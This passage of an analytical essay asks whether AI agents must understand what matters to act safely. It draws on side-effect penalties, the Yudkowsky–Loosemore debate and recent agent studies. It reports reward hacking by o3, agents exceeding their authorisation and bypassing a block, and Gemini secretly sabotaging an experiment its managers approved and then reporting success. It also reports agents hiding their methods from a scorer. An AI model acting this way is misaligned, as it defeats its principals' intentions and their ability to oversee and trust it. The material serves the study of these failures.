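The main reply to the sceptics is that a system can learn to respond to the reasons for and against an action, and that this serves the same purpose as caring. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) develops this idea by defining an autonomous action as behaviour that can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only physical causes, whereas a man who holds his breath to stop his hiccups also has a reason, which need not be good but must be coherent enough to explain what he did. A machine could in principle meet this standard without feelings or sympathy.

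Hooker and Kim derive ethics from the requirement that reasons be coherent. If my reasons justify an action, they must justify it for anyone who has the same reasons. Suppose a self-driving ambulance uses its siren to save time on trips that are not emergencies. If every ambulance did this, other drivers would ignore sirens and no time would be saved, so the plan is self-defeating. The designer can't avoid this problem by allowing the siren only between two particular addresses from 9 to 10 am, because the real reason for using it is still to save time. Hooker and Kim also argue that an agent must not adopt a plan if it is rationally bound to believe that the plan interferes with someone else's plan.

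The test of universal adoption is little help in the laptop case. If every agent deleted unchecked files to free up space, the space would still become free, so the plan doesn't defeat itself. The rule against interference does better, because the doctors plan to open the records on Monday and nobody has plans for last year's poster. But if the receptionist meant to reuse the poster, deleting it would interfere with her plan too. Under the rule, both deletions would then be wrong, and it provides no way to rank losing patient records as worse than losing a poster.

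Hooker and Kim think that a network's output causes a robot's behaviour but isn't a reason for it, so an autonomous system would also have to produce reasons and check whether they are coherent. The reasons a language model states are weak evidence of why it acted, so a better test is to change the facts and see whether its behaviour changes. If the agent leaves the file alone because the key has no copy, it should become willing to delete the file once a copy exists, and renaming the file should make no difference. An agent that passed many such checks would be sensitive to this reason in the way the clinic needs, whether or not it cared about anything.

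A sceptic can answer that care extends to unforeseen situations. A nurse who cares about her patients looks out for anything that could hurt them, even if her training never covered it, while an AI system's learned sensitivity to danger may be limited to dangers like those in its training data. This is the most useful version of the sceptical argument because experiments can test it by hiding dangers in unfamiliar places.

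Training also affects what a system becomes sensitive to. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) distinguish people's actual preferences from ethical principles they can reasonably defend, and note that we learn about the two in different ways. A model trained on what people say and approve of mainly learns their preferences. For example, a model that has learned from the messages of an office that treats backups as a nuisance may treat them the same way.

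For some decisions, people may be owed more than good conduct. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that leaving high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even if the system always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Her examples are relationships that already carry obligations, such as a judge's or a doctor's. A defendant may reasonably want a judge who feels the weight of a prison sentence. That is a reason to keep certain decisions with people, but it doesn't show that a machine would decide less well, and it doesn't apply to routine work such as handling a clinic's files.

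### Rewards and penalties

In reinforcement learning, designers represent how much an outcome matters by the reward they give it. Only the ratios between rewards affect which behaviour is best. A reward of 3 for freeing disk space and a penalty of 1,000 for losing the patient records lead to the same best choices as a reward of 0.003 and a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore sets how much freed space would make up for losing the records. Outcomes the designers didn't foresee have a weight of zero.

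Some researchers have tried to avoid the need for a complete list by penalising the agent for side effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Let x be the state after an action and b the baseline, which is the state if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is a weight multiplied by

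d = (1/N) Σₛ max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0),

where the sum covers all N states and R(b, s) measures how easily the agent can get from b to s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the laptop's world has just four states, because a file can be present or absent and the office printer can be on or off. If the agent waits, it can still reach all four. If it permanently deletes the file, it can no longer reach the two in which the file is present.

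| State | Reachable after waiting | Reachable after deletion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| File present, printer on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| File present, printer off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| File absent, printer on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| File absent, printer off | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average loss is 2/4, or 0.5. With a weight of 10, the penalty is 5, which is more than the gain of 3 from freeing the space, so the agent leaves the file alone. If the file is the only copy of the key, the penalty protects the patient records without anyone having to tell the agent about them.

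But the table is the same if the file is last year's poster. The penalty is still 5, so the agent doesn't delete the poster either. If freeing the space were worth 6, it would delete either file. No weight would make it delete the poster and keep the key, because the penalty counts lost options regardless of whether they matter.

A richer description of the world helps a little. Suppose it also includes whether the patient records are open or locked, which makes eight states, and that they are currently locked. Deleting the poster still closes off half of the states. Deleting the key closes off six of the eight, because the records can never be opened again, so the penalty rises to 7.5. With a gain of 6, the agent would now delete the poster and keep the key. But this works only because someone thought to include the records in the description. Deleting a file with the only licence code for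 an old card game would also get a penalty of 7.5 if the description included whether the game would run.

A side-effect penalty also depends on its baseline, the state with which it compares the world. Krakovna and colleagues describe a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry diner. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, since eating it is irreversible. Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline removes that reason. But an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may then put it back and let it smash, because it would have smashed if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that once the vase is safe, putting it back counts as a new side effect.

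Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure something slightly different. They give the agent a set of extra goals that it isn't trying to achieve and penalise it for changing how well it could achieve them. For each extra goal i, the penalty includes

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect for that goal after taking action a, or after doing nothing (∅), in state s. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need. In small grid worlds, randomly chosen extra goals were enough to prevent several kinds of damage.

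Random goals have the same limitation as equally weighted states. If one extra goal is to have the file present and another is to have the printer on, deleting the file prevents the first and doesn't affect the second, whichever file it is. The penalty would protect the key more strongly if "be able to open the patient records" were among the goals and had a large weight. Someone would have to add that goal, so the judgement about what matters would still come from outside the formula.

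### Tests of whether models notice what matters

A language model might supply the missing weights, since its training text contains a lot of evidence about which losses people mind. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. It compared six leading models with professional philosophers and with people who had no special training. The models generally did better than the untrained people on short ethical stories from earlier studies. But several models did significantly worse than people on newly written scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details.

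The reversal suggests that the standard stories had made the task much easier by including few irrelevant details. This is a milder form of the frame problem, because the relevant facts were at least somewhere in the text. The result doesn't cover all models, and those from 2025 are now well behind the best.

A model can also reach an acceptable verdict for irrelevant reasons. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models dilemmas with two options and found that the models' choices could change with the wording of the prompt, including the labels on the options. A label such as "Case 1" or "(A)" has no moral significance, so a choice that depends on it isn't based on what matters morally.

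In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate output, from moral competence, which is producing it based on the considerations that make it appropriate. The two are hard to tell apart because a model may reproduce the kind of answer that people gave to similar questions. They call this the facsimile problem. Ordinary test questions are poor at detecting such imitation because the model may have seen many like them. Better tests would use unfamiliar cases and change one consideration at a time. The paper is a research proposal and doesn't establish how competent any current model is.

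Good answers matter less if an agent stops considering the stakes once it has a task. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The 90 tasks included requests that were harmful in context, ambiguous instructions, and contradictory or impossible goals. Across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, agents showed this tendency in 80.8 per cent of cases on average. Language models judged the runs and agreed with human judges about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the tasks to expose the tendency, so the rate in ordinary office work is probably much lower.

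The transcripts help show where the agents went wrong. Some considered how to carry out the request but never whether they should. Others justified a harmful step by saying the user had asked for it. Still others wrote down a concern and then went ahead anyway, so recognising the gravity of the action, at least in words, did not stop them. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their permission about as often when this caused direct harm as when it did not, which also suggests that an action's gravity had little effect on what they did.

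Shayegani and colleagues also tried prompting the agents to consider the context and safety of their actions. This reduced the problem, but a substantial amount remained. The reduction suggests that some of the agents could recognise the danger but had not been checking for it. On the clinic's laptop, such an agent might delete the key if the manager only asked for more space, but keep it if she also asked the agent to watch for anything irreplaceable.

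## Knowing what was meant and acting on it

Some agents write down a concern and then carry on regardless. They may understand what their principal meant and still do something else, a possibility the sceptical argument leaves out. If this happens often, an agent's misconduct is poor evidence that it failed to understand, and better understanding may not improve its conduct much.

### Whether a clever machine would do what we meant

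Writers on AI argued about this long before there were capable agents to test. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It brings about whatever future scores highest on its user's specification. The device has a button for users to press if they regret the result, and it steers away from futures in which someone presses the button. A user who has made a bad wish reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it, so that future scores well.

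The pump doesn't know what anyone wants, so the story leaves open whether a machine that did know would behave better. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that it would. He was responding to scenarios in which a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make people happy drugs them all, or rewires their brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Such a machine would have to be clever enough that nobody could stop it, yet believe that benevolence might mean forcing on people something they violently oppose. Loosemore thought it odd to call this machine superintelligent, since we would question the sanity of a person who proposed the same thing.

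1. A machine clever enough to overpower us would know that its own reasoning can go wrong.
2. If its programmers protested that its plan was not what they meant, it would have strong evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong.
3. An intelligent machine does not press on with a plan when it has strong evidence that the reasoning behind it was faulty.

Therefore a machine clever enough to overpower us would drop the plan.

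The machine would have plenty of reasons to doubt itself. Its abstract concepts have vague edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long calculations short. Loosemore called the assumption that it would ignore these flaws the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thought the assumption came from imagining a logic engine with explicit goal statements, a design nobody had built with human-level abilities. He thought the brain weighs many weak constraints at once, and he expected a system that did the same to be much less vulnerable to one badly worded goal.

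Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, who defended the scenarios, held that this kind of argument confuses what a machine knows with what it aims at. Suppose the programmers wanted V but built a machine that ranks plans by U. When they protest, the machine learns that they wanted V. It may now expect them to try to switch it off, but it still ranks plans by U, because U was never a claim about what they wanted. A contributor to the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explains that, in Yudkowsky's view, the machine would listen to and understand the protests, "even if they have no effect on its behavior". Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, and many use contraception anyway.

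This reply defeats the argument if the machine's goal is something like U, but not if the goal is to do what the programmers meant, because their protest is then evidence that the plan won't achieve the goal. Yudkowsky warned that a machine trying to make its programmers satisfied with its code might do so by altering their brains. Loosemore answered that a machine ordered to check before acting would have to check before altering anyone's brain. Loosemore is right if the machine must check before every action, but Yudkowsky is right if the programmers' satisfaction is just another result for it to bring about.

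Bensinger thought the safer of these machines would be hard to build, because designers have to set the goal while the machine is still too simple to understand what they mean by it. They therefore can't rely on its later understanding to get the goal right.

### The exchange of 2023

Language models learn a good deal about what people value from training on text, before their developers train them to act in any particular way. In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued on the forum LessWrong that this should change how people view a difficulty that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had stressed, that of specifying a function that rates outcomes as people would. GPT-4 could already do something close to this for ordinary outcomes described in words. Barnett accepted that the pessimists had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but he stressed that people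 could now ask a model for such ratings and read its answers, before AI systems had become very dangerous.

Yudkowsky, Bensinger and others replied that the hard part had always been getting a system to act on human values, and that GPT-4's good answers to moral questions did not show that this was solved. Caution is also warranted because a judge that rates ordinary outcomes accurately may rate some strange ones much too highly, and a system that searches for the highest rating will tend to find those. This happened on a small scale with Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy player.

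Both sides accepted that a model could know what people want, but they disagreed about how much that helps. That depends partly on how reliably systems act on what they know.

### Three explanations for one mistake

Suppose an agent deletes photographs that its principal wanted to keep. One explanation is that the agent didn't realise she wanted them. Another is that its training rewarded results. If deleting files without asking led to high scores, training made the agent more likely to do it, whatever the agent could have said about it. The agent may also have known that she wanted the photographs, without that knowledge affecting what it did. These explanations lead to different predictions.

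| Explanation | Its answer if someone asks about the action | Effect of clearer orders or more reasoning | Where mistakes should be common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor comprehension | It approves | Large | Vague or ambiguous instructions |
| Training that rewards results | It may well disapprove | Small | Tasks with a score to raise or an obstacle to completion |
| Knowledge that fails to govern action | It disapproves | Large only if they bring the knowledge to bear on the choice | Anywhere, including mistakes that gain nothing |

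The last two explanations can both be true, since training on results may be why some knowledge has no effect. They differ most clearly over mistakes that gain nothing, such as walking into a wall, because rewards for results don't encourage them. The position Yudkowsky and Bensinger defended is closest to the second explanation, but they imagined a machine that consistently pursues one unintended goal.

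### Tests of o3

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, provided the first good evidence that comprehension isn't always the problem. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 behaved on automatically scored programming and research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation, but its program interfered with the timing and returned the answer that the scoring software had already worked out.

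METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. The boat-racing agent that went in circles for points could not have answered such a question, because it had no notion of what a race is for.

METR then tried to make the intention clearer by adding one of four instructions to a task and running o3 on it 20 times with each. Telling the model to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

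These figures have limitations. The ten answers are repeated judgements of a single plan. METR counted a run as cheating if the model described a plan to cheat in its first response, whether or not the plan would have worked. With only 20 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent. METR also acknowledges that o3 had probably noticed that the research scenario was contrived, and might have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real. OpenAI's systems occasionally flagged the prompt as a breach of its usage policy, and METR then reran it. If this happened more often when o3 was cheating, the count of 14 cheating runs is too low.

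Poor comprehension may still explain some of the cheating. On some other tasks, o3 consistently judged that its tricks were what the user wanted. METR also suggests that a model might see a test as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. Such a model would be misunderstanding the situation, though this explanation is less plausible when the prompt tells the model not to cheat.

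The pattern of cheating fits training on results better. An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, and in every run of one of them. Possible reasons METR gives include the difficulty of the research tasks and the model's access to the whole scoring program. On another task, o3 often tried to read the answers to contest problems from its files, although the answers weren't there. METR counted this as cheating because it looked like a habit from training. The model received no reward for its scores in any of these tests, so its behaviour reflects what earlier training had made likely.

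People who tried the same tasks were paid according to their scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. But they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so.

Neither side of the old dispute described a system quite like o3. It recognised that a plan went against the user's intention and proposed it anyway, which Loosemore's argument gives no reason to expect. But it completed most of the software tasks without cheating that METR detected, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine that relentlessly pursues a single wrong goal.

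The tests are also relevant to Barnett's suggestion. If a model can recognise cheating, developers could use it to judge another model's work and train the second model to avoid whatever the first flags. METR warns that this would discourage the cheating the judge detects and reward any it misses. It cites OpenAI research in which models trained this way sometimes kept cheating in ways that were harder to detect.

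### Overstepping under pressure

In a benchmark of newer models by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 per cent) as at high effort (19.1 per cent), which suggests that a failure to think the instructions through was not the cause. For individual combinations of model and harness, the change from low to high effort ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and none of these changes was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

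The researchers built the tasks to tempt agents to overstep, so 19.2 per cent does not estimate how often they do so in everyday work. Each task contains at least one of 14 pressures. For example, the instruction might be vague about its scope, an old instruction might seem to apply when it no longer does, or the proper procedure might take more steps than an unauthorised shortcut.

In 118 tasks the agent faced malicious pressure, such as a planted message ordering it to do something its principal had not authorised. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6 per cent of runs under malicious pressure and 23.5 per cent under ordinary pressure. One possible reason for the difference is that developers have trained models to distrust planted orders but have paid less attention to ordinary temptations.

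The harness affected how often some models overstepped. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 14 per cent of runs with two of the harnesses and 18.9 per cent with the third. The model's general knowledge about permission was the same in each, so it can't explain the difference. The harnesses gave the model different standing instructions and managed its context differently, and either could affect how it interpreted a task or whether it applied what it knew.

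Some cases are unclear even to people. In one task, a performer asked an AI agent to send her show dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human checker thought this went beyond what she had authorised, but the language model that judged the runs did not. When the limits of an instruction are this uncertain, it makes little sense to ask whether the AI agent knew it was crossing them.

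Agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they consulted the principal before finishing the task, compared with 21.6 per cent of the other runs. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted in 45.6 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 8.3 per cent, but the difference in overstepping remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easy to notice. The principal was also a simulation that always replied and refused anything out of scope, which real people don't always do.

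An ordinary error can be enough to lead an agent to act beyond its task. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a web page, and simulated everyday problems, such as a missing file or a page that no longer existed. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with such an error (65 per cent), the agent did or planned at least one thing that posed a medium or high risk to security, privacy or safety. Agents searched unrelated folders, emailed strangers and weakened security settings. The same method found only one such behaviour in 406 successful runs without an error.

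The agents had much the same jobs in both conditions, so a general failure to understand the jobs can't explain the difference. It seems more likely to come from training that rewards an agent for continuing until something works. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, more reasoning didn't help.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 found that something was blocking its access to a website, stopped, and recorded what it had found. But the harness was in a mode that prompts the agent to keep going until it reaches its goal. Under pressure from that prompt, the agent bypassed the block and kept looking for a file that had never existed.

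Agents can also misjudge the consequences of persisting with a task. While Jha and colleagues were preparing the study, an agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it read every text file in the researcher's public code collections. One file contained a well-known set of safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security.

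The 65 per cent figure depends on a broad definition of unsafe behaviour, which includes actions some users would welcome, such as looking in another folder for a missing file or writing to a website's owner to ask for it. The researchers had also given several agents full access to the computer. The figure therefore doesn't show how often agents knowingly did something their users would have forbidden.

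### What agents recognised and what they reported

Some agents knowingly act against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, of which 25 involved both deception and overreach (knowingly going beyond the task). In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. Concealment is good evidence that an agent knew its user would disapprove, because an agent that expected approval would have no reason to hide what it had done.

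But METR selected incidents in which the agent acted deliberately, so the list can't show what share of all failures are deliberate. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, where it chose the most interesting of more than 100 cases of successful cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models. That number may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. Two companies' incidents reached METR anonymously. A language model graded their severity. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

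The text an agent writes before it acts can be more direct evidence of what it knows. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models to work in fictional companies. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, but its managers decided to go ahead. The model wrote that cancelling the job would alert them and that the key was "to intervene subtly". It then secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when a manager asked direct questions.

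Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. Eleven other models together intervened secretly in only one of 220 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios likely to produce such behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be a test, though not in this one.

It is harder to tell what an agent knew when it writes nothing about the problem. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 worked for Marcus, a founder who was closing his company. It sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and, at Marcus's request, removed the record of a $35,000 payment to him. GPT-5.5 had read the relevant files but never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In another run of this scenario, it recognised that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. The model could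 therefore recognise the problem, but that doesn't prove it did so in the first run.

Agents also responded differently to the same situation in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a security test. AFP reported that nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack. According to Social Europe, the agents expected a scorer to object to how they had reached their answers and tried to hide their methods, while a minority refused to take part, considering it "unethical" and outside their task.

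The article, an opinion piece, argues that AI agents have no real agency. It treats the refusals as random variation because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. That may be right, but a model that sometimes gives a good reason for refusing can evidently recognise the reason, and the variation is in whether that reason affects what it does.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This result alone is compatible with all three explanations, because it doesn't show whether the model knew where its authority ended.

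An agent's account after the event is weaker evidence than what it wrote beforehand, because a model can recognise a mistake in a transcript that it never considered while making it. When o3 said that its plan went against the user's intention, it showed that it could recognise this once someone asked, but not that it had considered the question while planning.

Still, o3's answers are better evidence than the OpenClaw agent's confession, which followed a question that repeated Yue's order. METR didn't tell o3 what the user wanted, and on other tasks o3 gave the opposite answer, so it wasn't just saying whatever the question suggested.

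Some evidence also predates o3's answers. OpenAI ran a classifier written by METR on the model's private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries and shared the 15 highest-scoring cases. METR confirmed that the model had been reasoning about how to cheat. But written reasoning can also misrepresent what led to an action.

An agent's omissions are also hard to interpret. In the tests with simulated errors, agents left about half of their risky behaviour out of their final reports, including 41 per cent of the risky actions that had succeeded. Some of these omissions may have been concealment. But a final report is usually a short summary, and an agent that didn't realise an action was risky would have had no particular reason to include it.

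### The belief-action gap

Researchers can also estimate what a system believes without relying on its own account of why it acted. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model that had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. The model could see the whole map at every step and reasoned in writing before choosing one of four moves. The researchers used probes on its internal activity to estimate what it believed about its position, the key and the door, and inverse reinforcement learning to estimate from its moves how much it valued each situation.

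Let V(s, a) be the value of the situation that move a leads to from state s, and let m be the move the model actually made. E is an average over the possible states, weighted by how likely the model believes each one to be. Compared with an agent that knew the true state and always made the best move, the model can expect to lose

Δ = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − E[V(s, m)].

This loss has two parts, Δ = R + I, where

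R = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, m)]

I = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)].

R, the belief-action gap, is how much the model loses by not making the best move given what it believes. I is how much it loses because it isn't sure which state it is in.

Suppose the model is 80 per cent sure that it is in square A, and otherwise thinks it is in square B. In A, moving left is worth 10 and moving right is worth 0. In B, the values are reversed. On average, left is worth 8 and right is worth 2, while an agent that knew its position would always get 10. If the model moves right, it gets 8 less on average than that agent. Of this loss, 6 is the belief-action gap, because the model's own beliefs favoured moving left, and 2 is due to missing information. If it moves left, the gap is zero and it loses only the 2 due to missing information.

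The researchers calculated these quantities for 3,194 decisions, once with the model's normal reasoning and once when they forced it to choose a move immediately.

| | Immediate move | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected loss, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Missing information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap made up 69 per cent of the loss when the model moved immediately and 46 per cent when it reasoned first. Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs, even though those beliefs, as measured by the probes, were less definite afterwards. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that more reasoning made no difference, because they compared two levels of reasoning, while this experiment compared reasoning with none.

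The gap also differs from disobedience. V represents what the model itself seems to value, so a model with no gap could still pursue something its principal doesn't want. The old dispute was about such a machine, whose actions fit its beliefs and goals perfectly.

The estimates of value are the weakest part of the study. They correctly predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves without reasoning and 45.2 per cent with it, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing. If the estimates are wrong, a move that is consistent with the model's beliefs and values can look like a failure to act on its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues also tested only one model on one map, and they point out that a probe shows what information researchers can extract from a model, which may differ from the model's beliefs.

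Some of their other evidence doesn't depend on the estimates of value. They also asked the model about the same maps separately, and they give three examples in which it correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen to move. Walking into a wall gains nothing, so these cases suggest that the model knew about the wall but didn't act on that knowledge. But three examples can't show how often this happens, and the model chose its moves partly at random, which could explain an occasional mistake.

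The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to see which move it preferred. In the decisions where they also asked it six questions about its situation, its preference changed 682 times. Only 14 of those changes came with an answer switching between right and wrong. Of 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, 66 happened while all six answers were correct, so the model often abandoned a good move without losing track of its situation.

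Text in the reasoning had a much stronger effect. In one test, the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, without giving any new information about the map. This always changed the model's preferred move if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70 per cent, and did so in 62.5 per cent of cases where the probability was at least 95 per cent. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

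## Safety by limits, guards and asking first

An agent that acts against what it knows does no harm if something else stops it in time. A lift carries people up and down a tower without understanding what a person or a fall is, although the sceptical argument assumes that acting safely in unforeseen cases requires understanding. The lift's designers worked out what could go wrong and built a remedy for each danger. If the car descends too fast, a governor that spins as the car moves trips a brake that grips the guide rails. A switch on each door cuts the motor's power while the door is open, and a load sensor keeps an overfull car from leaving.

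An aircraft's autopilot has a harder job because conditions in the air are less predictable than in a lift shaft. But engineers have equations, checked over decades, that describe how an aircraft responds to its controls. Many autopilots also disconnect and warn the pilots when important sensors fail.

Both machines are safe because people understood the task and limited the machine to it. An automated system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it should work. Suppose Rosa, a farmer, buys a drone that sprays her wheat and steers itself with a trained network. Its domain might require daylight, wind below 20 kilometres an hour, a position inside the field's boundary, and nobody within 50 metres. These conditions protect people only if a sensor or person detects when one of them fails and the drone then has a safe response, such as landing. Simple instruments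 can measure wind and position, but detecting a person in tall wheat is much harder.

### Simple guards

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers traditionally justify trust in systems that pose serious risks. This dependability approach requires a nearly complete understanding of how every critical component behaves, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components. Engineers who follow it therefore surround a learned component with simpler ones that they understand and that can overrule it, instead of trying to make the learned component itself trustworthy. They also use several layers of protection, so that no single failure causes an accident.

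Rosa's drone could have a geofence, a short program that compares the drone's position with a map of the field and lands the drone if it crosses the boundary. A nuclear power station's shutdown system works in the same way, stopping the reactor when a reading such as temperature passes a fixed limit, whatever the control computer is doing. Such a guard doesn't depend on why something went wrong. The drone lands whether its network misread the field, learned a bad habit from its rewards, or failed to act on information it had.

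The guard needs a safe action to fall back on, such as landing in a wheat field. Simply stopping would not be safe for a machine that ventilates a patient.

Software agents can have simple guards too. The harness can send deleted files to a recycle bin, cap the agent's spending, or let it read emails but not delete them. These guards work without any understanding of what the files or messages are worth. But a guard has to cover every way of reaching the same result. A filter that blocks commands containing the word "delete" won't stop the agent from overwriting a file with an empty one, so the limit belongs in the file system, which handles every change to a file.

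Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, note that conventional software can check some solutions that only AI can generate. For example, a neural network might find a rota for 200 nurses that suits nearly all of them, and a few lines of code can then confirm that every nurse gets enough rest between shifts.

### Guards that have to learn

The geofence won't stop the drone from spraying someone walking through the wheat. A guard against that has to recognise people in camera images, and the systems that do this well are learned. Engineers then understand the guard no better than the network it monitors. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, that anyone who vouches for a system needs its model of the world to be accurate. When learned perception builds that model, they argue, nobody can vouch for its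 accuracy to the standard the dependability approach sets.

One response is to add a second learned system, different from the first, as a guard. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov say in *Mitigating potential deviations* that how much this helps depends mainly on how correlated the two systems' failures are. Suppose the drone's network misses one person in 100, and so does the guard. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 10,000. But if anyone crouching in tall wheat is hard for a camera to see, the guard might miss half the people the drone misses. Both would then fail once in 200, fifty times as often, and testing each system separately wouldn't reveal this. A heat sensor would probably help more than a second camera, because it tends to fail in different cases. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed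 in the same way as the primary ones.

Guards on software agents have the same problem when a limit concerns what an action means. A user may want to forbid "anything that spends money", but the agent's tools have technical names that don't mention spending. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort the tools by their consequences. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one type of action, the program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools of that type and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 per cent. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. However, the tools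 in the test were described honestly, and a malicious developer could write misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

General-purpose agents are the hardest case. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is difficult even to specify correct behavior for an agent that can do almost any office task, and that checking a system built around a language model will probably take more AI. They still conclude that engineers should stop trying to align opaque models, which they call an intractable problem, and build systems that use AI safely.

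That conclusion is convincing for Rosa's geofence but less so for an office agent. If the only available guard is another language model, making the guard reliable is much the same problem as making the agent reliable. However, judging one proposed action is a narrower job than planning a whole task. The learned gate that Zhao and colleagues tested made agents safer on digital tasks, though it missed some dangers. Such a gate is useful as one layer among several, but engineers can't vouch for it nearly as well as they can for a lift's brake.

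### Who draws the limits

Even a perfect guard only enforces the limit someone gave it. Suppose a public footpath crosses a corner of Rosa's field. A geofence around the whole field will keep the drone off the neighbour's land but still let it spray people on the path. Whoever drew the boundary needed to think about where the spray would go, what Rosa wanted and how badly it could hurt someone. The sceptic says a safe system must make these judgements, but with a limit, a person makes them beforehand instead of the machine making them as it acts.

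This works well if the person understands the setting and it changes little, as with a lift shaft. In an open setting, the person has to decide about cases she can't foresee, and a blunt limit may be the only kind that covers them. "Never delete anything" protects even the files nobody thought of, but it also stops the agent from clearing out the rubbish, which is the job Dana wanted done.

Lifts and autopilots show that a machine can perform a task safely without understanding it. A sceptic can still make the weaker claim that someone must understand the task, and that if the machine doesn't, the people who set its limits must. On this view, a machine that doesn't understand its task is safe only in situations those people anticipated, or under limits so strict that they didn't need to anticipate them.

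### Whether agents ask when they should

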